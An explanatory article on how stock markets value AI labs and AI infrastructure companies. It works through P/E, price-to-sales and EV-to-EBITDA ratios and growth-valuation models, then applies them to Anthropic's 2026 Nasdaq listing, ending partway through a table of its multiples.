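# How stock markets value AI labs and AI infrastructure companies, and what price-to-earnings ratios reveal

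## What is a price-to-earnings ratio, and which companies are being compared?

The price-to-earnings (P/E) ratio is a company's share price divided by its annual profit per share. Investors use it to compare how much they pay for profit in different businesses. Many of the companies that build artificial intelligence, or supply the computers it runs on, now sell their shares on American stock exchanges, so anyone can calculate the ratio for a chip maker and compare it with that of a data-centre operator. These comparisons require care because several of the companies make no profit and many are one another's customers.

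### Price, profit and the ratio between them

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It gives its holder a proportional claim on the profit left after the company has paid its suppliers, staff, lenders and taxes, and usually a vote. The share price times the number of shares is the company's market capitalisation, which is the market price of the shareholders' stake in the business.

The share count has to include every share with a claim on profit, even those that do not trade. Anthropic, the AI lab that makes the Claude models, has several classes of share, of which the public can buy Class A. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, Class N shares belong mainly to business partners and generally have no vote, but otherwise carry nearly the same rights as Class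 A. Both classes therefore count towards market capitalisation. The founders' single Class F share has 50.1% of the votes on most matters but adds nothing to market capitalisation, because it has no claim on profit.

A hypothetical company with 100 million shares at $50 each has a market capitalisation of $5 billion. If it made a profit of $200 million over the past twelve months, or $2 a share, its P/E is $50 divided by $2, or 25. (Dividing $5 billion by $200 million gives the same answer.) This is the trailing P/E, because it uses profit the company has already made. If analysts expect a profit of $250 million over the next twelve months, or $2.50 a share, the forward P/E is 20, a fifth lower than the trailing P/E at the same share price.

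The trailing P/E uses published earnings, which soon go out of date for a fast-growing company. The forward P/E is only as good as the earnings forecast behind it, which often leaves out costs the company regards as unusual. Dividing the trailing P/E by the forward P/E shows how much analysts expect profit to grow. For example, a trailing P/E of 25 divided by a forward P/E of 20 is 1.25, which means analysts expect profit to rise by 25%. A reader who compares one company's trailing P/E with another's forward P/E will mistake some of that expected growth for a difference in valuation.

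### When profit is small or missing

The P/E ratio is meaningless when a company loses money. If the invented company loses $100 million, or $1 a share, its P/E is minus 50. If it loses twice as much, its P/E is minus 25, which is closer to zero even though the company is doing worse. Data services generally print a dash instead of a negative ratio. A tiny profit can make the ratio very high. If the company earns $2 million, or two cents a share, its P/E is 2,500, mostly because its profit is so close to zero.

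AI companies often have no usable P/E, even when they are growing fast, because they make a loss. One example is CoreWeave, a neocloud, which is a company that rents out data centres filled with AI chips. Its revenue rose 168% in a year to $3.661 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but it made a net loss of $709 million, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Its loss in the same quarter of 2025 was $110 million, according to figures in dpa-AFX's *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026).

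Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Operating profit is profit from running the business, before interest and tax. Anthropic attributed the change mainly to $5.0 billion of computing capacity under costly short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching scheme.

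For the first half of the year, Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion, although its operating loss was only $693 million. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the large net loss to notes that the company had to revalue as its share price rose, so a higher valuation increased the reported loss.

One good quarter can also greatly change a trailing figure. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, made a net profit of $4.4 billion, or 35 cents a share, in the third quarter of 2026, against a loss of $5.5 billion a year before. Trailing profit covers four quarters, so replacing the year-old loss with the new profit raised the total by $9.9 billion. Operating profit was $2.79 billion, so at least $1.6 billion of the net profit came from outside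 the company's operations.

### What analysts use instead

The simplest substitute is the price-to-sales ratio, which is market capitalisation divided by yearly revenue. Any company with paying customers has revenue, so this is the usual measure for AI labs and other young firms without profit. However, it doesn't measure how much of each dollar of revenue becomes profit, which may be 40 cents in one business and nothing in another.

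The choice of year matters here too, especially for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. By Rijo's figures, its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, twelve times the $1.38 billion of a year earlier. Multiplying that quarter by four gives an annual run rate of about $68 billion. Revenue over the latest four quarters was at most about $38 billion, assuming the last quarter of 2025 brought in no more than the first quarter of 2026. At the same share price, the price-to-sales ratio based on those four quarters, called the trailing ratio, is therefore close to double the one based on the run rate.

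Price-to-sales also ignores debt. Enterprise value, or EV, adds a company's debt to its market capitalisation and subtracts its cash, which gives the price of the whole business, including the part financed by lenders. If the invented company owes $2 billion and holds $500 million in cash, its enterprise value is $6.5 billion. With yearly revenue of $1 billion, its price-to-sales ratio is 5 and its EV-to-sales ratio is 6.5. Analysts prefer EV-to-sales for unprofitable companies that borrow heavily. These companies look cheap on price-to-sales because borrowed money paid for much of the equipment that brings in their revenue, and the ratio leaves out that debt.

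The last substitute is enterprise value divided by EBITDA, which is profit before interest, tax, and the yearly charges for the wear and ageing of assets. If the invented company's EBITDA is $500 million, the ratio is 13. Analysts use it for businesses with expensive buildings and machines, where interest and wear can wipe out a profit. CoreWeave's net interest bill for the quarter, for example, was $846 million, more than its whole loss. Leaving tax aside, the company made about $137 million before interest, even after the charge for ageing chips, which EBITDA would add back. Ignoring that charge is debatable, since chips wear out and have to be replaced. But EBITDA does let analysts compare an operator that has borrowed with one that has not.

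### The companies

Seven groups of companies take part in the comparison.

| Group | What it sells | Examples | Usual multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labs | Access to the frontier models they train | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Price-to-sales |
| Neoclouds | Rented data centres full of AI chips | CoreWeave, Nebius | EV to sales, EV to EBITDA |
| Landlords of data centres | Space, power and cooling, usually for tenants' own machines | Equinix, Digital Realty | EV to EBITDA |
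| Chip makers | Processors and the parts around them | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom | P/E |
| Cloud giants | Computing on the largest scale, beside other large businesses | Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet | P/E |
| Social media firms | Advertising | Meta, Pinterest | P/E |
| Software firms | Subscriptions to programs | Salesforce, Adobe | P/E, or EV to sales if unprofitable |

Some companies belong to more than one group. Alphabet, the parent of Google, runs a search engine, trains its own frontier models, designs its own AI chips (called TPUs) and rents out computing. SpaceX is harder to classify. It owns xAI, the lab that makes the Grok models, and Gerut describes a segment named "Super Intelligence" that includes Grok, the social network X, and computing capacity leased to Anthropic and Google. That segment brought in $7.56 billion of SpaceX's $14.6 billion revenue in the third quarter, and most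 of the rest came from Starlink, the satellite internet service. Any multiple for SpaceX therefore reflects all these businesses combined.

Anthropic may not stay a pure lab either. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company plans to set up its own data centres. Official industry codes don't help classify such companies, since the code on Anthropic's registration statement, 7372, is for packaged software.

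### One dollar, several revenues

These companies also pay one another. In the first half of 2026, for example, Anthropic spent 55 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute and infrastructure, meaning the data centres and chips that train and run its models, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Its other costs came to about 49 cents, leaving a small operating loss. A year earlier, compute and infrastructure alone cost about two dollars for every dollar of revenue.

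Much of the 55 cents is revenue for the companies that rent capacity to Anthropic, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon and SpaceX. These companies have many other businesses, so CoreWeave is a clearer example of how an operator uses such money. According to EconoTimes, CoreWeave expects revenue of $13 billion to $13.3 billion in 2026 and plans capital expenditure of $37 billion to $39 billion. That is nearly three dollars spent on chips, buildings and electrical equipment for each dollar of revenue. At that rate, an operator that received 55 cents from a lab would spend more than $1.50, with lenders and shareholders providing the difference.

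Nvidia, the chip maker, counts the sale of a processor as revenue on delivery, while the operator that buys it spreads the cost over several years. During a building boom, Nvidia therefore reports its profit well before operators report most of the expense. Nvidia in turn pays the factories that make its chips, chiefly those of TSMC in Taiwan.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, depended even more heavily on its suppliers in 2025. It had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors. The figures come from accounts that journalists obtained and that OpenAI has not filed publicly. They imply that OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it collected from all its customers.

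Adding up the revenues of labs, operators and chip makers counts the same customer's dollar two or three times. The groups' profits are also linked, because a chip maker's sales this year depend on what operators and labs expect to earn in later years.

The contracts determine who bears the losses if those expectations fail. Anthropic must pay for its compute while its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. According to Zinner, Anthropic must pay at least $44.9 billion to Microsoft through May 2033 and $110.0 billion to Amazon through April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. The minimum for Google is about $121.3 billion in the amended filing that Rijo describes, and Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases of all kinds total about $895.4 billion. The SpaceX deal could bring SpaceX up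 to $120.5 billion by 2029, but it is less binding because either company can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027. SpaceX would then have to find another customer for the chips.

Some suppliers also finance Anthropic. Google bought about $10.0 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and has promised up to $20 billion more, subject to conditions. Amazon bought about $5.0 billion and has promised up to $15 billion more, released in stages as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and provides a line of credit for the rent. Some of the revenue these suppliers book from Anthropic may therefore be money that they or another supplier provided. That makes the revenue weaker evidence of demand than payments from an unconnected buyer would be, but it doesn't make the revenue false, since Anthropic has large sales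 to outside customers.

### Which of them the public can buy

The leading chip makers, cloud companies, social media firms and software firms have traded on stock exchanges for years, but the American labs are newer to the market. Anthropic's shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 under the symbol ANT, and the company reserved up to 20% of the shares on offer for individual investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public.

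Investors can't buy shares in xAI, the maker of Grok, on its own. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) identifies SpaceX as its owner, and SpaceX went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anyone who buys SpaceX shares to invest in xAI is also investing in rockets and satellites.

OpenAI remains private. It announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted its own registration statement, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). By September its chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying that the company would not rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). The company now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising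 Continues* (2026), a short item of 1 December that cites no source. Until it lists, OpenAI's shares have no daily market price, only the prices that investors agree in private deals, and most people can invest in it only through a listed shareholder such as Microsoft.

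## Why do some companies deserve higher multiples than others?

The hypothetical company from the previous section has a share price of $50 and an expected profit of $2.50 a share, so its forward P/E is 20. Whether that is expensive depends on the profits of later years, since shareholders have a claim on those too. Mauboussin and Callahan (2024), in *Valuation Multiples*, call a multiple a shorthand for the process of valuation. The share price reflects the cash the company is expected to generate over decades, while the profit in the ratio covers a single year. Writing out the full calculation shows the assumptions about later years that the shorthand leaves out.

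### Steady growth

A share is worth the present value of everything its holders will receive. The discount rate, r, is the yearly return investors require. At 9%, a dollar due in one year is worth 92 cents today and a dollar due in two years is worth 84 cents. If a company pays D per share next year, and the payout then grows at a rate g forever, the price is

Price = D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + D(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

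Each term equals the one before it times (1 + g)/(1 + r). As long as g is smaller than r the terms shrink, and they add up to

Price = D / (r − g)

Economists know this as the Gordon growth model. The payout D is less than the whole profit, because a company has to invest to grow. If it keeps a fraction b of its profit and earns a yearly return R on that money, its profit rises by b × R. Growth at the rate g therefore uses up a fraction g/R of profit and leaves 1 − g/R for shareholders. Putting that in place of D and dividing by next year's profit gives

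Forward P/E = (1 − g/R) / (r − g)

Suppose investors require a 9% return, profit grows 4% a year, and new investment returns 20%. The company must reinvest a fifth of its profit, so it pays out $2.00 of its $2.50 profit per share. Its multiple is 0.8 / (0.09 − 0.04), or 16, and the share is worth $40. If new investment returns only 10%, the company must reinvest 40% of its profit to grow at the same rate, and its multiple is 12.

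If a company's new investments earn 9%, the same return shareholders require, its multiple is 11.1. A company that never grows and pays out all its profit has the same multiple, 1 divided by 0.09. Growth at that return adds no value, because each dollar shareholders give up in payouts buys an investment worth exactly a dollar. If new investments earn only 6%, the multiple drops to 6.7, and shareholders would be better off if the company stopped growing.

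Mauboussin and Callahan show the same effect in a more detailed model, using EV to EBITDA and a required return of 7.6%. For a company with light depreciation whose investments earn exactly 7.6%, the multiple is 8.8 whether earnings grow by 4% or 10% a year. If investments earn 24%, increasing growth from 4% to 10% raises the multiple from 11.4 to 18.6.

Market prices follow this pattern fairly well. In March 2024, Mauboussin and Callahan sorted companies by expected growth and by how far their return on capital exceeded its cost. The median multiple was 19.5 for companies above the midpoint on both measures and 14.0 for those with high returns but slower growth. Fast growers with low returns had a median of 11.7, barely more than the 11.4 of companies low on both. McKinsey's *Balancing ROIC and growth to build value* reports that many companies with high P/Es have extraordinary returns on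 capital but limited growth.

A company's multiple depends partly on the return it earns on new investment, which is easy to overlook even in a worked example. Mauboussin and Callahan derive a P/E of 20.6 for a company with a profit of $85, net investment of $6.25, growth of 4% and a required return of 8.5%. The company reinvests 7% of its profit to grow by 4%, which implies that new investment earns about 54% a year. If it earned a more ordinary 20%, with the same growth and required return, the P/E would be 17.8.

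### Fast growth that comes to an end

The steady-growth formula fails for a company growing faster than the discount rate, since the sum becomes infinite. No company can keep that up forever, so analysts divide the future into a fast phase of n years and a slower phase after it. With the subscripts 1 and 2 for the two phases, and q = (1 + g₁)/(1 + r), the multiple is

Forward P/E = (1 − g₁/R₁) × (1 − qⁿ)/(r − g₁) + qⁿ × (1 − g₂/R₂)/(r − g₂)

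The part before the plus sign is the value of payouts during the fast phase. The rest is the steady-growth multiple for the later phase, scaled up for growth during the fast phase and discounted to today. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, teaches a similar formula that gives value per dollar of current profit rather than next year's.

Suppose a company reinvests half its profit at a 30% return, so its profit grows by 15% a year for ten years. It then becomes the steady company described above, with 4% growth, a 20% return and a multiple of 16. At a 9% discount rate, the payouts of the first ten years contribute 5.9 to the multiple and everything after contributes 27.3, for a total of 33.2. More than four-fifths of the price therefore comes from profits more than ten years away. Mauboussin and Callahan note that the years beyond an analyst's explicit forecast commonly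 make up more than 75% of the estimated value.

The table shows how the forward P/E changes with the length of the fast phase and with the discount rate.

| Years of 15% growth | r = 8% | r = 9% | r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 16.0 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 30.0 | 23.5 | 19.1 |
| 10 | 43.7 | 33.2 | 26.4 |
| 15 | 62.5 | 46.0 | 35.5 |

If investors decide that the fast phase will last five years instead of ten, the multiple falls from 33.2 to 23.5, and the share loses 29% of its value even though next year's profit hasn't changed. Raising the discount rate from 9% to 10% lowers the price of the company with ten fast years by 21%, but that of a company that never grows by only 10%, because the fast grower's profits lie further in the future. We should therefore expect growth companies to have large price moves without much news about current profit. Leibowitz and Kogelman (1994) cite studies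 in which many major changes in share prices came from a change in the P/E.

Competition usually determines how long the fast phase lasts. Morgan Stanley (2026) states the standard view in economics that competition and maturing markets eventually push a company's return down to its cost of capital. The table is generous because it assumes the company earns 20% on new investment forever. If that return drops to 9% after the tenth year, the later multiple is 11.1 instead of 16, and today's multiple is 24.9 instead of 33.2.

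A high multiple should also fall over time, even if the company grows as expected. After ten years, the company in the example earns about four times as much profit and its multiple has fallen from 33 to 16, so its share price has almost doubled. Including payouts, shareholders have earned the 9% a year they required, so the lower multiple doesn't mean the original buyers overpaid.

Some companies grow faster than their own profits can finance. If profit grows by 40% a year and new investment returns 25%, then 1 − g/R is −0.6, so shareholders must put in 60 cents for every dollar of profit. Five such years, followed by the same steady phase, would still justify a multiple of about 51 at a 9% discount rate. But shareholders would receive nothing during those five years, and their return would depend entirely on the steady phase arriving as planned. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave are a more extreme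 case, with lenders providing much of the outside funding.

### The value of current profits and the value of growth

A little algebra turns the steady-growth formula into a sum:

Forward P/E = 1/r + g(1 − r/R) / (r(r − g))

The term 1/r is the P/E investors would pay if profit stayed at next year's level forever and the company paid all of it out. Morgan Stanley called this the "commodity" P/E in an earlier report. The other term is the value of growth opportunities, which is positive only if R is greater than r. Mauboussin and Callahan (2014) use the same division to connect P/Es with economic reasoning, calling the two terms "steady state" and "future value creation".

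At a discount rate of 9%, current profits, continued forever, account for 11.1 of any forward P/E. Growth opportunities therefore account for 31% of the price of the steady company with a multiple of 16, and 67% of the price of the company with ten years of fast growth. They account for more than the whole price of a loss-making company, such as a loss-making AI lab, because its current losses, continued forever, would have a negative value, so the profits a lab would need to justify its price require a separate calculation.

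The split shows how much of a price depends on growth, but the result depends on the assumed discount rate. If the rate is 8% instead of 9%, current profits account for 12.5 of the multiple and growth for correspondingly less. The split also doesn't distinguish a company with a few very profitable projects from one with many projects that earn slightly more than the required return.

### Why uncertain growth can raise a price

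The calculations so far assume a known growth rate, which is least realistic for young companies in a new industry. Lubos Pastor and Pietro Veronesi, economists at the University of Chicago, argue that uncertainty about a company's growth rate makes its shares more valuable.

If a company pays out all its profit, has a discount rate of 9%, and is certain to grow 4% a year, its multiple is 1 / (0.09 − 0.04), or 20. If growth will instead be either 2% or 6%, with equal odds, the company is worth 14.3 times its profit in the slow case and 33.3 times in the fast case, for an average of 23.8. The average growth rate is still 4%, but the price is 19% higher.

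The extra value comes from compounding. A dollar of yearly profit grows to $3.24 after 30 years at 4%. It grows to $1.81 at 2% and $5.74 at 6%, and the average of those two amounts is $3.78. *Stock Valuation and Learning about Profitability* (Pastor and Veronesi, 2002) gives a similar example. After ten years, a business that grows by either 5% or 15% a year has an expected size of 2.84 times its starting size, while one certain to grow by 10% a year reaches 2.59 times. Investors are therefore paying for higher expected profits rather than for uncertainty itself. An analyst who averaged the possible profits for each future year, instead of compounding an average growth rate, would reach 23.8 directly.

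If this is right, multiples should tend to fall as companies age and investors learn what they can earn. Pastor and Veronesi tested this on American companies from 1963 to 2000, using the ratio of market capitalisation to book value (the shareholders' capital recorded in the accounts). Among companies that paid no dividends, the valuations of a typical one-year-old company and an otherwise identical five-year-old one differed by almost 27%, with the younger company's being higher. The relation between age and valuation held after they controlled for current and future profitability.

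*Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (Pastor and Veronesi, 2004) examines whether uncertainty about future profitability could explain dot-com valuations. When the Nasdaq index peaked on 10 March 2000, its companies traded at 8.55 times book value. The paper's model assumes that their yearly return on book value would exceed that of older companies by 3 percentage points for an expected 20 years, and that investors required a premium of 3 points for holding shares in general. If investors had been certain of the companies' advantage in returns, the ratio in the model would have been only 4.87. A ratio of 8.55 requires uncertainty about that advantage with a standard deviation of 3.38 points.

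That much uncertainty also implies that Nasdaq prices should swing by about 47% a year, close to the 41% to 47% that Pastor and Veronesi measured in 2000. Without uncertainty, the model produces swings of only about 25%. The model with uncertainty can also account for much of the crash. Nasdaq companies' profitability fell from 9% in 1999 to minus 3% in 2000. In the model, that drop would make investors cut the expected advantage from 3 points to 0.9, which would reduce the ratio from 6.9 to 3.4, close to the actual 3.5 at the end of 2000.

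Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) concludes that AI shares' multiples will fall as the technology's economic importance becomes clearer. In the example above, if investors learned that growth would be 4%, the average they already expected, the multiple would drop from 23.8 to 20 and the share would lose 16%. But some companies' multiples may not fall. If investors learned that growth would be 6%, the multiple would rise to 33.3.

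### Objections to explaining a boom this way

The effect can depend heavily on extreme outcomes. Pastor and Veronesi give the example of a share that trades at 50 times its dividend, at a discount rate of 20%. Known growth would have to be 18% to justify that price. If growth is instead equally likely to fall anywhere in a range with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, an average of 13.06% is enough. But the top of that range is 19.99%, and growth that close to the discount rate would produce a multiple above 7,000. Growth rates above 19% have a probability of only about 7%, yet they contribute 31 to the multiple of 50. The full Nasdaq model avoids infinite or near-infinite multiples by assuming that competition eventually ends a company's unusual profits, but the result depends on when competition arrives. If investors expect it after 15 years instead of 20, matching both the price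 and its swings requires an advantage of about 5 percentage points instead of 3.

The explanation is also hard to check independently. Pastor and Veronesi infer the amount of uncertainty from the prices they want to explain, then argue that this amount is plausible because prices were volatile. But speculation can also make prices both high and volatile, so the volatility doesn't show which explanation is right. They acknowledge that some investors behaved irrationally and claim only that irrationality isn't needed to explain the prices. Their model also requires optimism as well as uncertainty. Amazon's return on book value was minus 126% in 1999, yet the model matches both the prices and the volatility of Amazon and the travel site Priceline only if investors expected the two companies' returns on book value to exceed those of older companies by about 10 percentage points.

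Companies in one industry compete for the same customers. Each of ten AI companies may have some chance of dominating the market, but they can't all do it. If the industry's total profit were known, uncertainty about which company would earn it could not raise their combined value. Uncertainty therefore supports high prices for a whole sector only if the sector's total future profit is very uncertain.

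The most important objection for AI is that the discount rate may not stay fixed. Pastor and Veronesi hold it fixed because, in their model, news about one company's long-run profitability is unrelated to the wider economy, and investors can protect themselves by owning many different shares. That is reasonable for one small company, but less so for a technology that may affect most industries at once. Investors would want a higher return for a risk they cannot spread, and a small increase is enough to cancel the effect. In the example with growth of 2% or 6%, raising the discount rate from 9% to 9.7% brings the multiple back to 20.

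In 2009, Pastor and Veronesi built a separate model of this kind of risk, in which good news about a new technology can eventually push prices down because widespread adoption turns a risk to a few companies into a risk to the whole economy. Gutierrez and Ready reran the model in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited* (2026). They found that, with its standard settings, prices rise and then crash only if the economy must decide on one preset date whether to adopt the technology. If it can adopt at any time, risk builds gradually and prices keep rising.

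Gutierrez and Ready also compared the 2009 model with market data. Prices and profitability fell together at the end of the dot-com boom, whereas if rising risk had ended it, prices should have fallen while profitability was still improving. For AI companies, share prices and profitability rose together from October 2022 to December 2025, when their data end. Their criticism doesn't affect the argument about uncertain growth, which depends on expected profits, but it weakens the idea that successful adoption of AI must bring AI share prices down.

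### Reading a single P/E

Very different companies can have the same multiple. A forward P/E of 20 fits a company with no growth if investors require a 5% annual return. It also fits a company that grows by 5% a year and earns 25% on new investment, if investors require 9%. And it fits a company that pays out all its profit and is equally likely to grow by 1.3% or 5.3% a year, if investors again require 9%.

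Debt and spare cash also affect the ratio. A business with a profit of $100 million and a market capitalisation of $3 billion has a P/E of 30. If it borrows $1 billion at 5% to buy back shares, then, ignoring tax, its profit falls to $50 million and its market capitalisation to $2 billion. Its P/E rises to 40, although the business is the same. As McKinsey's *The right role for multiples in valuation* explains, borrowing raises a P/E whenever the debt-free P/E is greater than 1 divided by the interest rate, which here is 20. Spare cash has a similar effect because it earns little interest. McKinsey found that the electronics retailer Circuit City had a P/E of 22.3 in 2004, but 14.9 without its cash and the interest on it.

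Companies compared on the same day all face the same interest rate on safe government bonds, but they still differ in risk, growth and return on investment. Comparisons over time are harder because interest rates also change, and AI itself may affect those rates.

Suppose a company's multiple drops from 20 to 16 in a year. Investors may have raised the return they require from 8% to 9%, because interest rates rose or the shares came to look riskier. If the required return stayed at 8%, the same drop would follow if expected growth slipped from 4% to about 2.5%, or if the expected return on new investment fell from 20% to 11%. Lower growth or poorer returns would be bad news about the business itself, but interest rates can rise without any change in the company's prospects. The multiple is 16 in every case, so an investor has to look at bond yields, profit forecasts and the company's investment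 spending to find out which of these happened.

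## How does the stock market value AI labs?

Anthropic is the clearest example of what public investors will pay for an AI lab, because nearly all its business is training models and selling access to them. In its first two and a half weeks on the Nasdaq, valuations of the company ranged from about $1 trillion to more than $2 trillion, partly because the share price changed and partly because people disagreed about how many shares to count.

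### The flotation and the first weeks of trading

In May 2026, private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, including the $65 billion they invested. *Anthropic's IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that by the end of September the company was guiding investors towards a valuation close to $2 trillion. The guidance then fell, and on 10 November Anthropic proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each.

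Demand was stronger than those terms suggested. The Business Times (2026) reports in *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion...* that on 18 November the company priced the shares at $83 and increased the number on offer to 980 million, raising $81.3 billion, the most in any IPO. The banks running the sale then used an option to buy another 147 million shares. In its closing announcement, Anthropic (2026) put the total at $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold. Seven business partners (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC) bought a further $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the same price.

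Anthropic's shares first traded on 19 November at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, and closed that day at $97.17, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). At that close, investors who received shares in the offering were up 17%, while anyone who bought at the first trade was down 13%. On 24 November the shares closed at $81.92, below the offer price, and at one point that week they fell to $73.85.

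Anthropic's shares recovered just as fast. They closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On 3 December they rose 8.3% to a record close, as the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026) reports. Within 17 minutes of the opening bell the next morning, they touched $124.17 and then dropped to $114.44, 5.45% below the previous close, according to the same newspaper's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). Those figures imply a close of about $121 on 3 December.

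The price therefore rose 68% from its lowest point to its highest in less than two weeks, during which Anthropic published no new quarterly results. The price may swing this much partly because few of the shares trade. The offering sold 1.127 billion shares to the public, about 8% of the total. Most other holders have signed lock-ups, agreements not to sell for a set period after the offering. *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026) says the price could move again because of the end of these lock-ups, sales by insiders and a planned launch of futures on the shares.

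### How many shares to count

When Anthropic published its price range on 10 November, ABC News' *Anthropic seeks $70 to $78 a share in new IPO filing* (2026) put the company's value at about $1.3 trillion. Dina put it at $1.4 trillion at the top of the range, or about $1 trillion without stock options and restricted shares. The estimates differ mostly because they count shares differently.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026), a post on a little-known website, takes its share counts from the amended prospectus and shows its arithmetic. About 13.09 billion shares would exist after the offering, worth $1.02 trillion at $78 each. Employees also held options to buy 1.77 billion shares and about 1.07 billion restricted stock units, which become shares once an employee has stayed long enough or met other conditions. Including both brings the count to 15.93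 billion shares and the value to $1.24 trillion.

A valuation of $1.4 trillion at $78 a share implies an even higher share count, about 18 billion. The press valuations of $1.5 trillion at the offer price and $1.75 trillion at the first close imply the same count. The extra 2 billion shares presumably represent other rights to receive shares, such as notes that convert into stock.

None of these counts is exactly right. Leaving out employees' awards understates what a buyer pays for the business, because most of the awards will become shares and dilute everyone else. But counting each option as a full share overstates it, because the employee must pay the company to use the option. An option to buy an $80 share for $20 is worth at least $60, or three-quarters of a share. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) values all the options and restricted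 units at the full $83, an average of $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees. Employees' actual gain will be lower by the amount they must pay to use their options.

Anthropic sold 302 million more shares than was assumed in the 10 November filing, so it now has about 13.4 billion shares, or 13.7 billion if the earlier count left out the partners' purchase. The multiples below use 18 billion shares unless otherwise stated, to match the valuations in most news reports. Using 13.4 billion shares would make each multiple about a quarter lower.

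### Revenue, growth and price-to-sales

Anthropic's revenue for the four quarters to September 2026 was about $35.3 billion, according to *Anthropic's third quarter results* (Shao, 2026). Quarterly revenue rose from about $2.1 billion in the final quarter of 2025 to $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, which was nearly half the four-quarter total.

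Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The increase was also smaller in dollars, at $5.4 billion compared with $6.8 billion. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with those of OpenAI and others, and he expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. Early evidence suggests that growth is holding steady instead. Run-rate revenue, the company's estimate of yearly revenue at the current pace, rose by $10 billion in October to about $81 billion. Three months at that rate would compound to 48% growth, almost the same as in the third quarter.

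Much of the past year's growth came from existing customers. Rijo reports that the prospectus gives net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. About 250 customers each spent more than $10 million over twelve months. Such growth requires little marketing, but it could reverse quickly if large customers switched to another lab.

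Costs grew faster than revenue in the third quarter. Spending on compute and infrastructure rose about 77% to $9.9 billion, and its share of revenue rose from about 48% in the second quarter to 58%. The adjusted operating margin, which excludes employees' stock pay and non-cash donations, fell from 19% to 15%. Anthropic attributed the fall mainly to the expensive short-term computing contracts. Campbell Hutcheson, a researcher at Epoch AI, told Shao that paying extra can be rational for a lab because revenue often follows when a lab is the first to reach a new level of capability. Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, questioned whether revenue can grow fast enough to cover the company's future commitments.

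Goldman Sachs, one of the two lead banks on Anthropic's flotation, forecasts revenue of about $52 billion in 2026 and $136 billion in 2027 (Chittum, 2026, *Wall Street calls Anthropic 'a steal' and 'generational opportunity'*). Goldman has a reason to be optimistic because it earns fees from selling the shares. But Needham, a broker that was not among the 22 underwriters, expects similar growth in 2027, at 156% compared with Goldman's 161%.

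Goldman's 2026 revenue forecast for Anthropic looks low. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months, so the forecast leaves only $18.8 billion for the fourth quarter, while a quarter of the October run rate is $20.3 billion. The two figures may use different definitions of revenue. For later years, Anthropic is reportedly more cautious than Goldman, its bank. *高盛为Anthropic IPO强力背书* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese article based on reports by Bloomberg and the *Financial Times*, mentions an internal forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, whereas Goldman expects $442 billion in 2029.

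At the offer price, Anthropic's price-to-sales ratio was about 42 based on sales over the past four quarters, 29 based on Goldman's sales forecast for 2026, and 11 based on its forecast for 2027. The table also gives the ratio at later prices.

| 2026 | Share price | Value, 13.4bn shares | Value, 18bn shares | Price-to-sales, past four quarters | Price-to-sales, 2027 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
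| Offer, 18 November | $83.00 | $1.11tn | $1.49tn | 42 | 11 |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $1.49tn | $2.01tn | 57 | 15 |
| First close, 19 November | $97.17 | $1.30tn | $1.75tn | 50 | 13 |
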